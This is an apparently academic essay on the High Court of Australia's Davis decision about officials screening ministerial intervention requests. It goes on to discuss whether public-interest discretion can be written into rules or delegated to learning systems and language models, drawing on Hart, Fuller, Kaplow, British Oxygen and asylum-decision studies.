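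Requests arrive in large numbers, so ministers have issued instructions on how officials should handle them. Under instructions from 2009, every first request reached the minister in some form. Officials wrote a submission for each case they thought had "unique or exceptional circumstances", and put the others on a list with a short summary of the issues. New instructions in 2016 dropped the list, and officials sent a first request to the minister only if they assessed the circumstances as unique or exceptional. Otherwise they closed it. A repeat request also needed a significant change in circumstances. The examples of unique or exceptional circumstances included serious and irreversible harm to an Australian family, an exceptional economic, scientific or cultural benefit to the country, and legislation that had produced an unfair result in the particular case.

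Martin Davis, a British citizen, came to Australia on a working holiday in 1997 and applied for a partner visa. For about 16 years, until 2014, he mistakenly believed that he was a permanent resident, and he paid tax and bought property. In February 2019, after a tribunal had confirmed the refusal of a later partner visa, he asked the minister to intervene, citing his long residence and an elderly Australian who depended on him.

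A case officer wrote that there was no evidence that any Australian citizen would suffer hardship if Davis left, and that he had built up his investments and business ties knowing he had no right to stay permanently. An assistant director agreed that the case was not unique or exceptional and closed it. When Davis's representatives complained that the department had overlooked the elderly citizen, the assistant director treated their letter as a repeat request and closed that too, and the minister saw neither request.

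The other applicant, whom the court called DCM20, was a Fijian citizen who had lived in Australia since the early 1990s. Ministers had personally refused two of her earlier requests. According to her submissions to the High Court of Australia, an official's minute on the second occasion gave the assistant minister two options, to begin considering whether to exercise the power or to decline to exercise it. By her fourth request, in December 2019, she was caring full-time for her parents, who were Australian citizens, and was looking after a niece and nephew whose father had died. An official closed the request three weeks later.

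### The judgment and the dissent

In April 2023 the High Court of Australia ruled for both applicants by six judges to one. Chief Justice Kiefel and Justices Gageler and Gleeson wrote the main judgment. The government's general executive power lets a minister give officials administrative instructions, but a statute can limit that power. Section 351 made the minister alone the judge of the public interest, so the minister could not let anybody else make the final decision on it, whether the answer was yes or no. The judges accepted that a case could be in the public interest without being unique or exceptional, but concluded that the instructions used "unique or exceptional" as an approximation of the public interest. An official who closed a case for not meeting that description had therefore made the evaluation that Parliament reserved for the minister.

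The judgment left the minister considerable freedom. A minister may decide in advance not to consider a whole class of requests, provided objective criteria define the class. Those criteria cannot include whether an official or anyone else thinks intervention would be in the public interest.

Justice Edelman, who agreed with the result, illustrated the boundary with three hypothetical instructions. A minister might tell officials that she will consider no requests for a certain period. Or she might say she will consider first requests but no repeats. In both cases officials only carry out a decision she has made, even if they sometimes need judgement to tell whether a request is a repeat. But if she tells officials to work out which requests deserve her attention in the public interest, and to withhold the rest, they are making her decision for her. He thought the 2016 instructions were like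 the third example, though he called the line a fine one. He also pointed out that Parliament could easily have added a subsection allowing officials to decide which requests to refer.

The majority disagreed about how far officials may normally screen requests to a minister. The main judgment assumed that when a minister has a discretion but no duty to consider using it, Parliament ordinarily expects officials to pick out the requests worth the minister's time. Justice Gordon rejected that general assumption and would decide the question statute by statute. Her approach would make screening harder to justify for other powers, including some that the statute does not expressly require the minister to exercise personally.

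Justice Steward dissented because, in his view, the officials had exercised no legal power. Davis had no right to have his request considered, so closing it took no right from him, and the minister could still intervene if he heard of the case another way. Justice Steward considered the instructions a sensible way to find the strongest cases among many, and noted that the court had accepted similar evaluative criteria in earlier cases about the 2009 instructions. He found no basis in section 351 for distinguishing objective criteria from others, and considered the distinction unworkable.

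The majority was more convincing about what had happened to the applicants. Justice Steward, in dissent, accepted that a minister would probably never learn of a request that officials had closed, so the minister's legal freedom to intervene was of little use to them. The dissent had a stronger point about the remedy. The court declared that the officials had exceeded the government's power, which meant that nobody had yet lawfully dealt with the requests, but it could not order the minister to read them.

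### The instructions after Davis

The immigration minister, Tony Burke, issued replacement instructions on 4 September 2025, nearly two and a half years later. His *Negative Personal Procedural Decision (Section 351)* also applied to requests that had arrived since the judgment and that no minister had yet decided whether to consider. He used the method the court had left open, a personal decision covering whole classes of case. Ministers would not consider a request if, for example, it concerned a citizen or permanent resident, a person outside Australia with no right to re-enter, or someone on a bridging visa (a temporary visa often held by a person awaiting a decision) who still had another visa application under way. They would also not consider a request concerning anyone who met none of 12 criteria in a companion decision. Anyone whose request was excluded could make a new one under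 the new instructions.

Emigrate Lawyers, a migration law firm, reports that the minister refused to consider requests made on or before 11 April 2023, with limited exceptions. For new requests, the firm says the department refers a request only if the power is available in the case, the applicant has made the request properly, referral is not inappropriate, and the request meets at least one of the criteria in section 13 of the instructions. The minister amended the instructions on 17 September. The amended version has an exhaustive list of ten criteria and removes departmental discretion, according to MyVisa's *Ministerial Intervention* (2025), a migration adviser's guide.

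The Department of Home Affairs has similar instructions for other personal powers. *Ministerial Instructions for processing requests for Ministerial intervention under subsection 46A(2)* sets out which requests officials should not refer, which go to a minister in a full submission, and which go in a summary. *Ministerial instructions s48B* covers section 48B, which allows the minister to let a person whose protection claim has failed make another one.

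Moya Migration Law's *New Ministerial Intervention Guidelines Introduced* (2025) describes the change as a move from subjective to objective criteria. That is clearly true of the classes based on citizenship and visa status, which an official can confirm from a record. But an exhaustive list could still include criteria that require evaluation, such as serious hardship, so each item needs the same check as the elements of the security licence.

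The new approach can also disadvantage applicants. A fixed list would normally risk fettering a discretion, but the minister may use one under section 351 because he has no duty to consider anyone's request. *Davis* therefore ensures that the minister chooses the rule, but not that anyone considers the individual case. Someone in Davis's position, with an elderly friend who depends on him, could still lose if the objective criteria did not cover such a friendship.

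### What Davis implies for automated screening

*Davis* concerned officials, and the judges did not discuss software. The decision applies most directly to a program that can end a request without the minister seeing it. If the minister decides not to consider requests from people who already hold a permanent visa, a program could find those people in the visa database and close their requests. The legal risk from *Davis* would be low because the program would be carrying out the minister's rule, as the officials did in Justice Edelman's examples of what is permitted.

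Suppose a language model reads each request, scores how compelling the circumstances are and closes every request that scores below 40 out of 100. This looks much like the 2016 instructions. The score is used as a proxy for the public interest, and a low score prevents the minister from evaluating that interest. Having an official close the low-scoring requests would not help, because the officials in *Davis* had no authority to make that evaluation either.

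The objection in *Davis* probably applies to a program as well as to an official. The judges were concerned that the minister had given up the central part of the power, and that is equally true whoever or whatever receives it. It would be odd if the minister could give a program a judgement that he could not give an assistant director. A department might argue that the judges objected to another person's opinion, and that a program has no opinion. It might add that the minister chose the model and the cut-off, so the rule is the minister's own, and that the model may well give the same file the same score every time. The judges did not define "objective" closely enough to exclude this argument. But consistent scoring does not turn a view about hardship into a fact, and the minister would know less about why the model scored a request at 38 than about why an official thought it unexceptional.

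The legal position is less clear for a model that predicts what the minister would think. When discussing repeat requests under the 2009 instructions, the main judgment distinguished between officials who acted on their own view of a case and officials who asked whether there was a basis on which the minister might find it exceptional. Only acting on their own view would have been a problem. A department could argue that using a model trained on the minister's past decisions is a way of asking the permitted question. But a request can meet the low threshold of "might" even when the minister would probably refuse it. A model that closed every request with less than an even chance of success would apply a much stricter test, and would be most likely to wrongly close the unusual cases for which the power exists.

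Software that only arranges or condenses the requests is easier to defend, as long as they all still reach the minister. The 2009 list did this for first requests, and the main judgment saw no similar problem with it. A minister who goes through 200 one-line summaries in an afternoon may therefore satisfy *Davis* without thinking hard about any of them. The danger then, as in *Peko-Wallsend*, is that a summary omits an important fact. If the summary of Davis's request had left out the elderly citizen, the minister could have decided personally without knowing the fact most likely to change the decision.

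*Davis* is much less relevant to powers that officials already exercise. A freedom-of-information officer or a prosecutor does not need a minister's personal decision, so a program that sorted their files would not take a decision away from a minister. The program could still fetter the official's own discretion or lack legal authority. Parliament can also change the law on personal powers, as Justice Edelman noted in describing a subsection it could have added for officials. A subsection for software would have to make clear that it applied despite the word "personally", and a general provision about computer programs may not be enough.

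## Whether the public interest can be written into rules

After *Davis*, the immigration minister replaced an open question about which requests deserved his attention with a list of criteria. An agency automating a public-interest decision with a rules-based system has to do something similar, because the system needs written conditions. Philosophers and lawyers have long doubted that such a list can be adequate. Some of their reasons are much stronger than others, and a hypothetical test for releasing government files helps to distinguish them.

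### A scoring rule for disclosure

Suppose an agency scores each file that a member of the public requests. Reasons to release the file add points, reasons to withhold it subtract points, and the agency releases any file with a total above zero. A journalist requests a file about a failed hospital contract. Release would let the public scrutinise how the agency spent its money (+6). The file names a junior employee, who has an interest in her privacy (−3). Investigators are still looking into the contract, and early release might hinder them (−2). The total is +1, so the agency releases the file.

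The next request concerns another contract. Scrutiny again scores +6. Several employees complained in confidence, and colleagues could identify them even with their names deleted, so privacy scores −5. An investigation is open here too (−2), so the total is −1 and the agency withholds the file. But this investigation concerns the minister in charge of the agency, who faces an election in five weeks and gains from every week of delay. A sensible official would now treat the open investigation as a reason to release the file, although it counted against release in the first case.

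The error comes from adding up the points. Let *s* be the points for scrutiny, *p* the points for privacy, and *i* equal 1 if an investigation is open and 0 if not. The total is *s* − *p* − 2*i*, so an investigation always subtracts two points. The agency can repair the rule by adding the term 4*im*, where *m* equals 1 if the investigation concerns the responsible minister and 0 if not. The total becomes *s* − *p* − 2*i* + 4*im*. The second file now scores +3, and the first still scores +1.

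A third file has the same points as the second, and the investigation again concerns the minister. This file also reveals that an accountant the investigators have not yet interviewed kept copies of some invoices. Release would warn the minister in time to pressure the accountant. Under the repaired rule, the file scores +3 and is released, although delay would now help the investigators. So the agency adds an exception for files that identify evidence the investigators have not secured. In a fourth file, the only such evidence is a document the investigators have known about for two years and never asked for, perhaps because the minister appointed their chief.

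Each repair requires a choice of wording. An exception that depends on a fact a program can check, such as whether the minister's name appears in the investigators' terms of reference, will miss some cases that matter. An exception that depends on whether the minister "gains from delay" will cover those cases, but somebody has to evaluate each one. The number of possible repairs also grows quickly with the number of facts. A test that adds up 12 yes-or-no facts needs only 12 weights, but there are 66 pairs of facts that might affect each other and 4,096 possible combinations of answers. Most combinations will never occur or will cause no trouble, but the agency does not know in advance which ones will occur and cause trouble.

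### Cases that nobody foresaw

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle explains how a decision that departs from the law can still be just. Laws have to be general, he argues, and on some subjects no general statement is correct in every case. A legislator therefore enacts what is right for the most part, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle blames neither the law nor the legislator for this, because human affairs are irregular. When an exceptional case arises, equity corrects the law by supplying what the legislator would have said if he had known about the case. Aristotle compares the result to the lead ruler that builders on the island of Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

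Equity in this sense gives an official only a narrow freedom, because Aristotle assumes that the law is right in most cases and ties the correction to the legislator's purpose. The official with the second file could rely on equity fairly confidently. Australia's Parliament forbids agencies to use embarrassment to the government as a reason for withholding some documents. A Parliament with such a rule would hardly want an investigation to shelter a minister until after an election.

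However, legislators do not always have a purpose that covers the case. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagines a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The ban plainly covers cars, buses and motorcycles, but the ordinary meaning of "vehicle" does not settle whether it covers a child's electric toy car, which shares only some of their features. Hart calls this uncertainty at the edges of general words "open texture". Rules of interpretation can reduce it but cannot remove it, because they use general words too.

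Hart did not think more careful drafting would solve the problem, because people who make rules have two connected handicaps. They cannot know every combination of circumstances that will occur, and so they have not decided what they want in the cases they failed to imagine. The people who banned vehicles from the park chose quiet over cars, but they never considered whether quiet mattered more than the pleasure of children with toy cars. Hart accepted that we could settle everything in advance if the world had a finite number of features and we knew all the ways they could combine.

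This difficulty is more serious than Aristotle's. The designers of the disclosure test may have had no view about investigations into ministers. If so, nobody can find out what they would have wanted, and whoever writes the exception is making new policy. Hart objects that rigid rules settle future questions "in the dark". A person who decides the case as it arises also makes policy, but knows the facts when doing so.

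Hart also explains why many rules work well. A legislature can prohibit killing because very few other circumstances change how we regard it, and exceptions such as self-defence are easy to describe. A rule about which side of the road to drive on works because either side will do, as long as everyone uses the same one. Public-interest tests usually lack both advantages, because no single fact about a file outweighs the others as killing does, and an arbitrary answer would not do. Hart's closest example to such a test is a legal requirement that an industry charge a "fair rate". A rate so high that it exploits the public is clearly unfair, as is one too low to keep the industry running. Hart sees no uniquely correct answer between these extremes, only reasonable compromises among conflicting interests.

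Even for fair rates, Hart describes a legislature asking a specialist body to study the industry and then write detailed rules for it. A disclosure agency could write similar rules for its extreme cases, such as one releasing every 30-year-old file that names no living person and concerns no continuing operation. Officials would still have to judge the difficult files, but they would have fewer files to judge overall.

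### Decisions that affect other decisions

Some public-interest questions are hard to put into rules because one answer changes the others. Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, calls such problems polycentric, or many-centred, an idea he takes from Michael Polanyi. One of his examples is a wealthy woman named Timken, who left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares" without saying how to divide them. A museum that gets the Renoir may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more, so nobody can place any one painting without considering the rest. Fuller compares this to a spider's web, where a pull on one strand changes the tension throughout, and a pull twice as hard may snap a strand and produce a different pattern.

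When resources are limited, whether a project is in the public interest can depend on which others go ahead. Suppose three companies want to build wind farms beside a power line that can carry electricity from only two. A rule that scores each farm separately might approve all three. It might also reject a mediocre site where the wind blows at night, even though that site would have best complemented one where the wind blows by day.

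Fuller, an American legal theorist, was writing about the limits of adjudication, in which parties present evidence and arguments to a judge. His analysis became influential in England and North America, according to *Fuller's Analysis of Polycentric Disputes and the Limits of Adjudication* (1994). It gives little support to officials who decide one case at a time. In another of his examples, a court finds a railway negligent because it did not build an underpass at a crossing where someone was hurt. The crossing is like every other on the line, and building underpasses at all of them might kill more people in blasting accidents than it saved. An official moved by one applicant's story could make the same mistake, but someone writing a rule for the whole line might notice it.

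Fuller thought that only management or bargaining could solve strongly polycentric problems, and software can help a manager. There are more than a billion ways to divide 30 paintings between two museums. A judge could not consider them all, but a computer could, provided that the museums can say how much they want each combination. Somebody still has to decide what would make the two shares equal. Fuller also warned that nearly every case has some polycentric elements, so their presence does not settle how a decision should be made.

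### Values without a common scale

The disclosure score measures privacy and public scrutiny in the same units. In the first file, scrutiny counts for exactly twice as much as one employee's privacy. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have both questioned whether values can always be compared this precisely. Values are called incommensurable when no common scale measures them.

One argument, based on small improvements, is that two options can be unequal even when neither is better. Suppose an official has thought hard about a file and finds neither release nor secrecy better. If the two options were exactly equal, any slight extra reason for release, such as one more informative page, should make release better. Often the official would still think neither option better, which suggests that they were never equal. Raz treats this as the mark of incommensurability. Chang thinks such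 options can still be compared, and calls them "on a par", a relation different from better, worse or equal.

A numerical score cannot represent this. Two totals are either equal or one is higher, and adding a tenth of a point to either breaks a tie. In some cases there may be an exact ranking that the official cannot see, but it is hard to say what would make the ranking exact when she already has all the facts. Since she must decide anyway, an analyst could calculate a rate of exchange between privacy and scrutiny from a long series of her decisions. But a second careful official's decisions might produce a different rate, and more information about the files would not show which was correct.

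An agency can still write a rule for cases where officials think neither releasing a file nor withholding it is better. It could, for example, tell them to release the file. That would be a choice in favour of openness, and it would be reasonable to ask who was entitled to make it.

### Who decides what the public interest is

People disagree about what serves the community, and governments change their answers. Australian ministers, under political pressure, chose different priorities when they changed the direction on character decisions in 2024. The democratic argument against defining the public interest by a fixed formula is that people who answer to voters should be able to make such changes, and a formula would bind them to an earlier government's priorities.

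Fuller compares courts with elections. We expect a judge to defend a decision with reasons that apply generally, but a majority wins an election because it is the majority, even if the voters cannot defend their preferences. Fuller calls this an impoverished view of democracy but thinks it contains some truth. If the weight of privacy against scrutiny is partly a matter of preference, an expert has no better claim than anyone else to set it at −3.

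Rules can also serve democracy, however. Parliament can debate a published formula and amend it, but it can hardly debate 4,000 separate decisions by officials who all weigh privacy differently. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, make a related argument about machine-learning systems under American law. The US Supreme Court long ago accepted "public interest, convenience, and necessity" as sufficient guidance when Congress gives power to an agency. A machine-learning system needs a goal that somebody has stated with mathematical precision, so Coglianese and Lai think that using one could make administration more accountable. (Whether such a system can exercise discretion without written rules is a separate question, for the next section.)

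Precise terms do expose choices that vague ones conceal, but this is useful only if the right people see the terms and can change them. If a contractor enters −3 for privacy in a settings file, Parliament has not chosen that number and may never hear of it. Software with undocumented rules can also keep applying a choice long after anyone would defend it. The democratic argument is therefore strong against a formula that is secret or hard to change, but weak against one that Parliament has enacted and reviews every year.

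### Fettering and the *British Oxygen* case

Courts have had to decide how far an agency may commit itself to a rule before it unlawfully fetters its discretion. The leading English case is *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), a House of Lords decision about a grant scheme run by the minister.

Under the Industrial Development Act 1966, the Board "may" make grants towards new machinery, normally of 20 per cent of the cost. British Oxygen bought gas cylinders at about £20 each and spent over £4 million on them in three years. That comes to roughly 200,000 cylinders, for which the grant at the normal rate would have been about £800,000. But the Board's policy was to pay nothing for any item that cost less than £25, as it had told the company in a letter three weeks before the Act came into force. The company argued that the Board was not entitled to make such a rule for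 itself.

The judges disagreed. Lord Reid, who gave the main speech, found nothing in the Act that guided the Board in choosing among eligible applicants or gave anyone a right to a grant. The minister could therefore adopt a limiting rule if he thought policy or good administration required it, but he had to act in good faith and could not be so unreasonable that he had not genuinely exercised the discretion.

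The company relied on an earlier case about a firm called Kynoch, which had wanted to build a wharf on the Thames. In it, Lord Justice Bankes had contrasted two kinds of public authority. One explains its policy to an applicant, hears him, and refuses unless his case is exceptional. The other decides not to hear any applications of a particular type. Lord Reid accepted the contrast but thought judges should not apply it literally in every case, and he saw no great difference between a policy and a rule. He thought a ministry that had dealt with many similar applications would almost certainly have a very precise policy, and he did not object to that provided the ministry was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". It could do so on paper, without an oral hearing. Officials had carefully considered British Oxygen's arguments, so the company failed to overturn the £25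 limit.

Viscount Dilhorne reached the same result but doubted that the Board always had to listen even this much. He thought it a waste of time to consider applications that were bound to fail under the policy, when applicants could ask the Board to change the policy instead. He also thought the Board was right to announce the limit, because companies could then avoid the expense of a hopeless application. His doubt is reasonable for a price limit, since it is hard to imagine why one £20 cylinder would deserve a grant when others did not. It would be much less reasonable for the disclosure test, where one unusual fact can turn a reason for secrecy into a reason for release.

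The £25 limit would be easy to automate, because a program could compare the price of each item with the limit. On Lord Reid's reasoning, the agency could probably defend the result as long as it had legal authority to use the program and an applicant with a new argument could put it to someone able to make an exception. The agency would be refusing to listen if an online form rejected the claim and offered no way to object, or offered only a comment box that nobody read.

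Lord Reid allowed the minister so much freedom partly because the Act gave no guidance on how to use the discretion. A law that requires an official to weigh the public interest for each document leaves less room for a general rule. An agency should therefore not assume that a court would accept the disclosure score just because the judges accepted a price limit for industrial grants.

### When rules cost less

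Individual judgement has drawbacks that the objections to rules can obscure. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the work each involves. A rule, such as "withhold every file while an investigation is open", sets out in advance what the law requires. A standard, such as "release files when this is in the public interest", leaves much of that to the person who applies it. Rules usually take more work to create, but standards usually take more work to use, because everyone who applies or tries to follow one has to work out what it requires. People are also more likely to act as the law intends if they can easily find out what it requires.

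Some invented figures show how these costs interact. Suppose the agency spends $600,000 on writing detailed disclosure rules. Deciding a request takes $400 of an official's time under the standard and $40 under the rules, so the agency saves $360 per request and recovers its spending after about 1,670 requests. Now suppose the rules produce three more wrong decisions in every hundred, and each wrong decision does $2,000 of harm. That adds an average of $60 to the cost of a request and raises the break-even point to 2,000 requests. If each wrong decision does $12,000 of harm, the added cost cancels the saving, and the $600,000 is never recovered.

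The calculation favours rules for common decisions with tolerable errors, like the industrial grants, and a standard for rare decisions with grave errors, like the minister's decisions on whether to intervene in migration cases. But putting a figure on harm requires a value judgement, and an agency that wants to automate has an incentive to choose a low figure.

Kaplow also points out that the choice between rules and standards is separate from how detailed a law should be. People who complain that a rule is crude are often objecting to its simplicity, and an agency could answer them by writing a more detailed rule. The exceptions in the disclosure test are an attempt to do this. They make the test more work to write, but a program can apply 60 conditions almost as easily as six, as long as it can establish the facts. An overworked official applying a standard might well consider only four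 or five.

Kenneth Culp Davis, an American administrative lawyer unconnected to the Australian *Davis* case, argued in *Discretionary Justice* (1969) that governments had much more discretion than they needed. He wanted agencies to eliminate the unnecessary part and structure the rest by publishing their policies, giving reasons and following their own precedents. An agency that was not ready to write a general rule could publish its answer to a hypothetical case. The disclosure agency could do this with the file about the minister. Its officials could then reason from the example, and applicants could hold the agency to it, even without a formula that covered the next case.

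### How much human decisions vary

The strongest evidence for rules comes from studies of officials who decide without them, or with only a loose legal definition. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, examined decisions at all four main levels of the US asylum system. Their data covered:

- 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers over seven years, all on applicants from 11 countries;
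- 140,000 decisions by immigration judges over four and a half years (the article gives the number of judges as 225 in one place and 247 in another);
- 126,000 decisions by the Board of Immigration Appeals over six years;
- 4,215 decisions by federal appeal courts in 2004 and 2005.

The study compared the grant rates of officials who worked in the same office and handled applicants of the same nationality, because a simpler comparison would have been misleading if one official had received more strong claims than another. Cases went to officials at random, so differences between the applicants should roughly even out over large numbers. Many of the comparisons covered only countries that had produced at least 500 claims in the 2004 financial year and had a national grant rate of at least 30 per cent from either the asylum officers or the immigration judges. Officials as a group evidently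 accepted that many people from those countries were genuine refugees.

In Miami's immigration court, a Colombian asylum applicant had a 5 per cent chance of success before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another. In one regional asylum office, some officers granted asylum to no Chinese applicants, while others granted it to as many as 68 per cent. For 60 per cent of the officers there, the grant rate for Chinese applicants was more than 50 per cent above or below the office's average. If the average had been 40 per cent, for example, those officers would have had rates below 20 or above 60 per cent.

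The asylum officers did have guidance. New officers took a five-week course with tests, each office held four hours of training a week, and a supervisor reviewed every decision. Judges' grant rates also varied with their gender and previous jobs, and applicants with better legal representation did better. These last findings are correlations, so they do not establish why a particular judge was more generous.

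Asylum officials apply a statutory definition rather than a public-interest test. An applicant has to show a well-founded fear of persecution on one of several legal grounds, and the official has to decide whether the account is true and meets the definition. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues expected some variation in judgements of honesty and relatively little in judgements of law. Officials who differ this much when they have a statutory definition seem unlikely to agree more about the public interest. Some disagreement about the public interest is lawful, however, whereas a judge who refuses a genuine refugee has made a mistake.

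Taylor, in *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context*, described such variation as déjà vu for anyone familiar with decisions by American agencies. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, also found significant variation between immigration courts and between judges in *Asylum System* (2008). More recently, Coglianese and Lai cited similarly marked differences between officials who decide disability benefit claims, and listed human weaknesses, such as fatigue and confirmation bias, that could affect any agency. They argue that one national algorithm could treat cases more uniformly, and that correcting it might be easier than retraining many officials.

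Uniform treatment would stop outcomes from depending on which judge hears a case, but it would not make the decisions right. A program could be consistent by refusing every Colombian applicant. A programmer could not determine from the Miami figures whether the judge with a 5 per cent grant rate or the one with an 88 per cent rate was closer to the law, and an average of the two could also be wrong. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommended better training and more independent appeals rather than quotas. The immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky worried that politicians would use the disparities as a reason to rein in or dismiss judges with unusual grant rates, according to WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*. Such pressure could bring judges' grant rates closer together without making their decisions more accurate.

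### Whether an agency's rules are good enough

Only Hart's argument comes close to showing that a complete set of rules is impossible. As long as new combinations of facts keep appearing, nobody can write rules today that will settle every future case as the rule-makers would have wished. But an incomplete set might fail in only one case in a thousand, and its failures might do less harm than the inconsistency of the Miami judges. Aristotle expected laws to have exceptions and still thought it right to enact them.

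The main difficulty with polycentricity is that planning many decisions together takes more information and computing than deciding them separately. For wind farms or railway crossings, the extra effort may be worthwhile. Incommensurability means that experts cannot discover the one correct set of weights for a test like the disclosure score, but people can still choose a set. It therefore raises the same question as the democratic argument, which is who has the right to choose the weights and to change them later.

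An agency can test how incomplete its own rules are. It could apply the disclosure score to 200 closed files and ask experienced officials which results they would change, and why. It would then add exceptions for their reasons and repeat the exercise with another 200 files. If the officials object to 20 results in the first batch and four in the second, all for familiar reasons, a little more drafting will probably be enough. But if they object to 18 in the second batch, nearly all for new reasons, the agency has no grounds to expect that adding another exception will complete the rules.

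The officials in such a test may be as inconsistent as the asylum judges, so at least two of them should read each file independently. If they disagree with each other as often as they disagree with the score, the agency has not shown that their judgement is better than the score. The disagreement may point to a question that Parliament or the minister should settle first.

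## Whether learning systems can exercise discretion

An agency whose written rules keep failing for new reasons, as in the test on closed files, could replace them with a learning system, such as a language model. Nobody would then have to foresee cases like the file about the minister's investigation. People who ask whether such a system can exercise discretion often treat three questions as one: whether its decisions match those of good officials, whether anyone can verify them, and whether the law allows it to hold the power.

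### Deciding without written rules

Suppose the disclosure agency has 10,000 closed files. Staff record the facts of each one, such as whether it names an employee or concerns an open investigation, and whether the agency released it. A system trained on these records estimates the probability that officials would have released a new file, say 0.72, and the agency releases every file whose probability is above a cut-off. If enough past files show officials treating investigations into ministers differently, the system will learn to do the same without anyone writing an exception.

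People still make important choices, such as which years of files to include, what the system should predict and where to set the cut-off. The system's output is also a forecast of what officials would do, which is different from a view about what serves the public.

A language model doesn't need the agency's old files. The agency can give it the new file, the Act and an instruction to weigh public scrutiny against privacy and harm to investigations. Unlike the scoring rule, a capable model can connect the investigation with the minister and the election five weeks away, and write a sensible paragraph about who gains from delay. But the instruction doesn't set how much each consideration should count, so the weighting comes from the developer's training. It may change when the developer releases a new version, without any decision by Parliament or the agency.

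### Judging a system by its results

Supporters of automation compare it with the officials it would replace. Coglianese and Lai find no intrinsic barrier in American law to replacing an official's judgement with a machine-learning system. American due process balances the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the burden on the government, so they think a system that made fewer errors at lower cost would probably satisfy it. They expect courts to accept a general explanation of how the system works and what data it uses, since officials do not fully explain their own thinking either. They cite research suggesting that algorithms could reduce jailing in bail cases by up to 42 per cent without increasing crime, and could help environmental inspectors identify up to 600 per cent more water polluters.

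In both examples, later events supply at least part of the answer, such as whether a factory exceeded its pollution limit, but no later event will show whether releasing the hospital file was in the public interest. Coglianese and Lai also set conditions that many discretionary powers would fail. An agency needs adequate resources, a precise goal, plenty of comparable past cases, and circumstances stable enough for those cases to remain a guide. They give fairness and reasonableness as examples of goals too vague for a learning system. A language model will produce an answer to a vague question, which removes the technical obstacle, but the agency still needs direction from the legislature on how to trade one value against another.

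The American law professor Eugene Volokh went further in his 2019 article *Chief Justice Robots*, arguing that we should assess an artificial judge by its output and ignore its method. In his view, we should accept a program if experts who read its opinions without knowing who wrote them find them at least as sound as an average judge's. This is a good answer to the objection that a program has no mind, because nobody inspects an official's mind before accepting her decision.

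Volokh's test is less convincing for discretion. When the decision whether to release a file is close, a skilled writer could make a persuasive case for either release or secrecy, and a language model can write both in a minute. Readers could approve either opinion, so their approval would show that the program argues well but would not justify letting it choose between them.

### Objections of principle

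In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, Reuben Binns, a British researcher on computing and law, defines individual justice as assessing a case on its own merits instead of generalising from other cases. A learning system generalises by design, so Binns thinks a person has to supply individual justice. A system trained on past immigration requests would treat the man with the fraud conviction as a combination of features he shares with earlier applicants. More data would only narrow the category the system puts him in.

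Officials also generalise. A caseworker may assume, perhaps wrongly, that people who lie on one form will lie on the next. But she can also notice a fact that no earlier case contained and decide that it matters. A scoring system cannot do this, because a fact with no field in the data cannot affect the score. Binns's objection is weaker against a language model that reads the applicant's whole letter, though whether the model gives an unfamiliar fact enough weight needs to be tested.

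*Against Predictive Optimization*, a 2023 paper by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, makes a narrower criticism, of institutions that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then base a decision on the prediction. Wang and her colleagues examined eight applications, including pre-trial risk scores, and found that the same objections applied to all of them. One is that the data often measure the wrong thing. A court may want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but the records show arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol. The gap is wider for public-interest decisions. An agency might be able to predict whether an applicant will reoffend, but the minister also has to consider the applicant's children, his lie and public confidence in the rules.

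In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Afrouzi argues against Volokh that a valid ruling has to rest on reasons, while even an accurate forecast of a good judge's ruling would rest on correlations in legal texts. Philosophers could dispute whether human reasoning is so different, but the objection also has a practical version. A system that reached the right result because of an applicant's surname would still have relied on an irrelevant consideration.

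Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, added an argument from dignity in *AI and Public Law* (2025), a lecture to British government lawyers. He objected that many systems assume past behaviour is the best guide to future behaviour, although people can break with their past. He also valued the experience of being heard by another human being, and wanted officials to remain as a "safety-valve" for unfair results, particularly in welfare and social housing. The argument about being heard is strongest where an official meets the applicant. An official who closes a written request after ten minutes offers little of that experience, so the argument supports hearings as much as it supports human decisions.

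In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American constitutional lawyer Aziz Huq examined the possible grounds for such a right and found them weak. He proposed instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that respects due process, privacy and equality. An applicant for a benefit with fixed conditions might well be better off with that right. It is less clear what it would guarantee the man with the fraud conviction, because no later outcome would show whether the machine had been well calibrated in his case.

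### What past decisions can teach

A developer who trains a system on past decisions has to treat them as correct. Yet the asylum figures from Miami suggest that outcomes can depend heavily on which judge hears the case. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model given only the judges' surnames still made useful predictions of outcomes. It also notes that models trained on rulings from different regions learn each region's sentencing patterns and implicit biases.

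Averaging judges' sentences does not establish the correct sentence. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study of criminal sentencing, used the judges' average sentence as its benchmark while acknowledging that the correct sentence is unknown. Every language model deviated less from that average than the judges did, and the study suggested that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

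That conclusion goes too far, because the models' results are evidence of consistency but not of accuracy. Suppose five judges would sentence the same offender to 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36 months. The average is 24 months, and their sentences differ from it by 7.2 months on average. A program that gave 24 months would have a perfect score, even if all five judges had been too harsh.

Training data will also usually be least useful for the powers that exist for exceptional cases, because there are few past examples. If only six of the agency's 10,000 files concern an investigation into the responsible minister, a system could get all six wrong, decide every other file correctly and be 99.94 per cent accurate. The agency could collect more files, but it might wait decades for another hundred like these.

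A system trained on past decisions also learns the policy those decisions followed. After the Australian government changed its direction on character decisions in 2024, a system trained on earlier cases would have kept giving people's ties to Australia their former weight. People would have had to make many decisions under the new direction before the system could be retrained. A language model has an advantage because an agency can give it the new direction on the day it takes effect. The agency would still have to check that the model follows the new direction, because most of the decisions in its training followed other policies.

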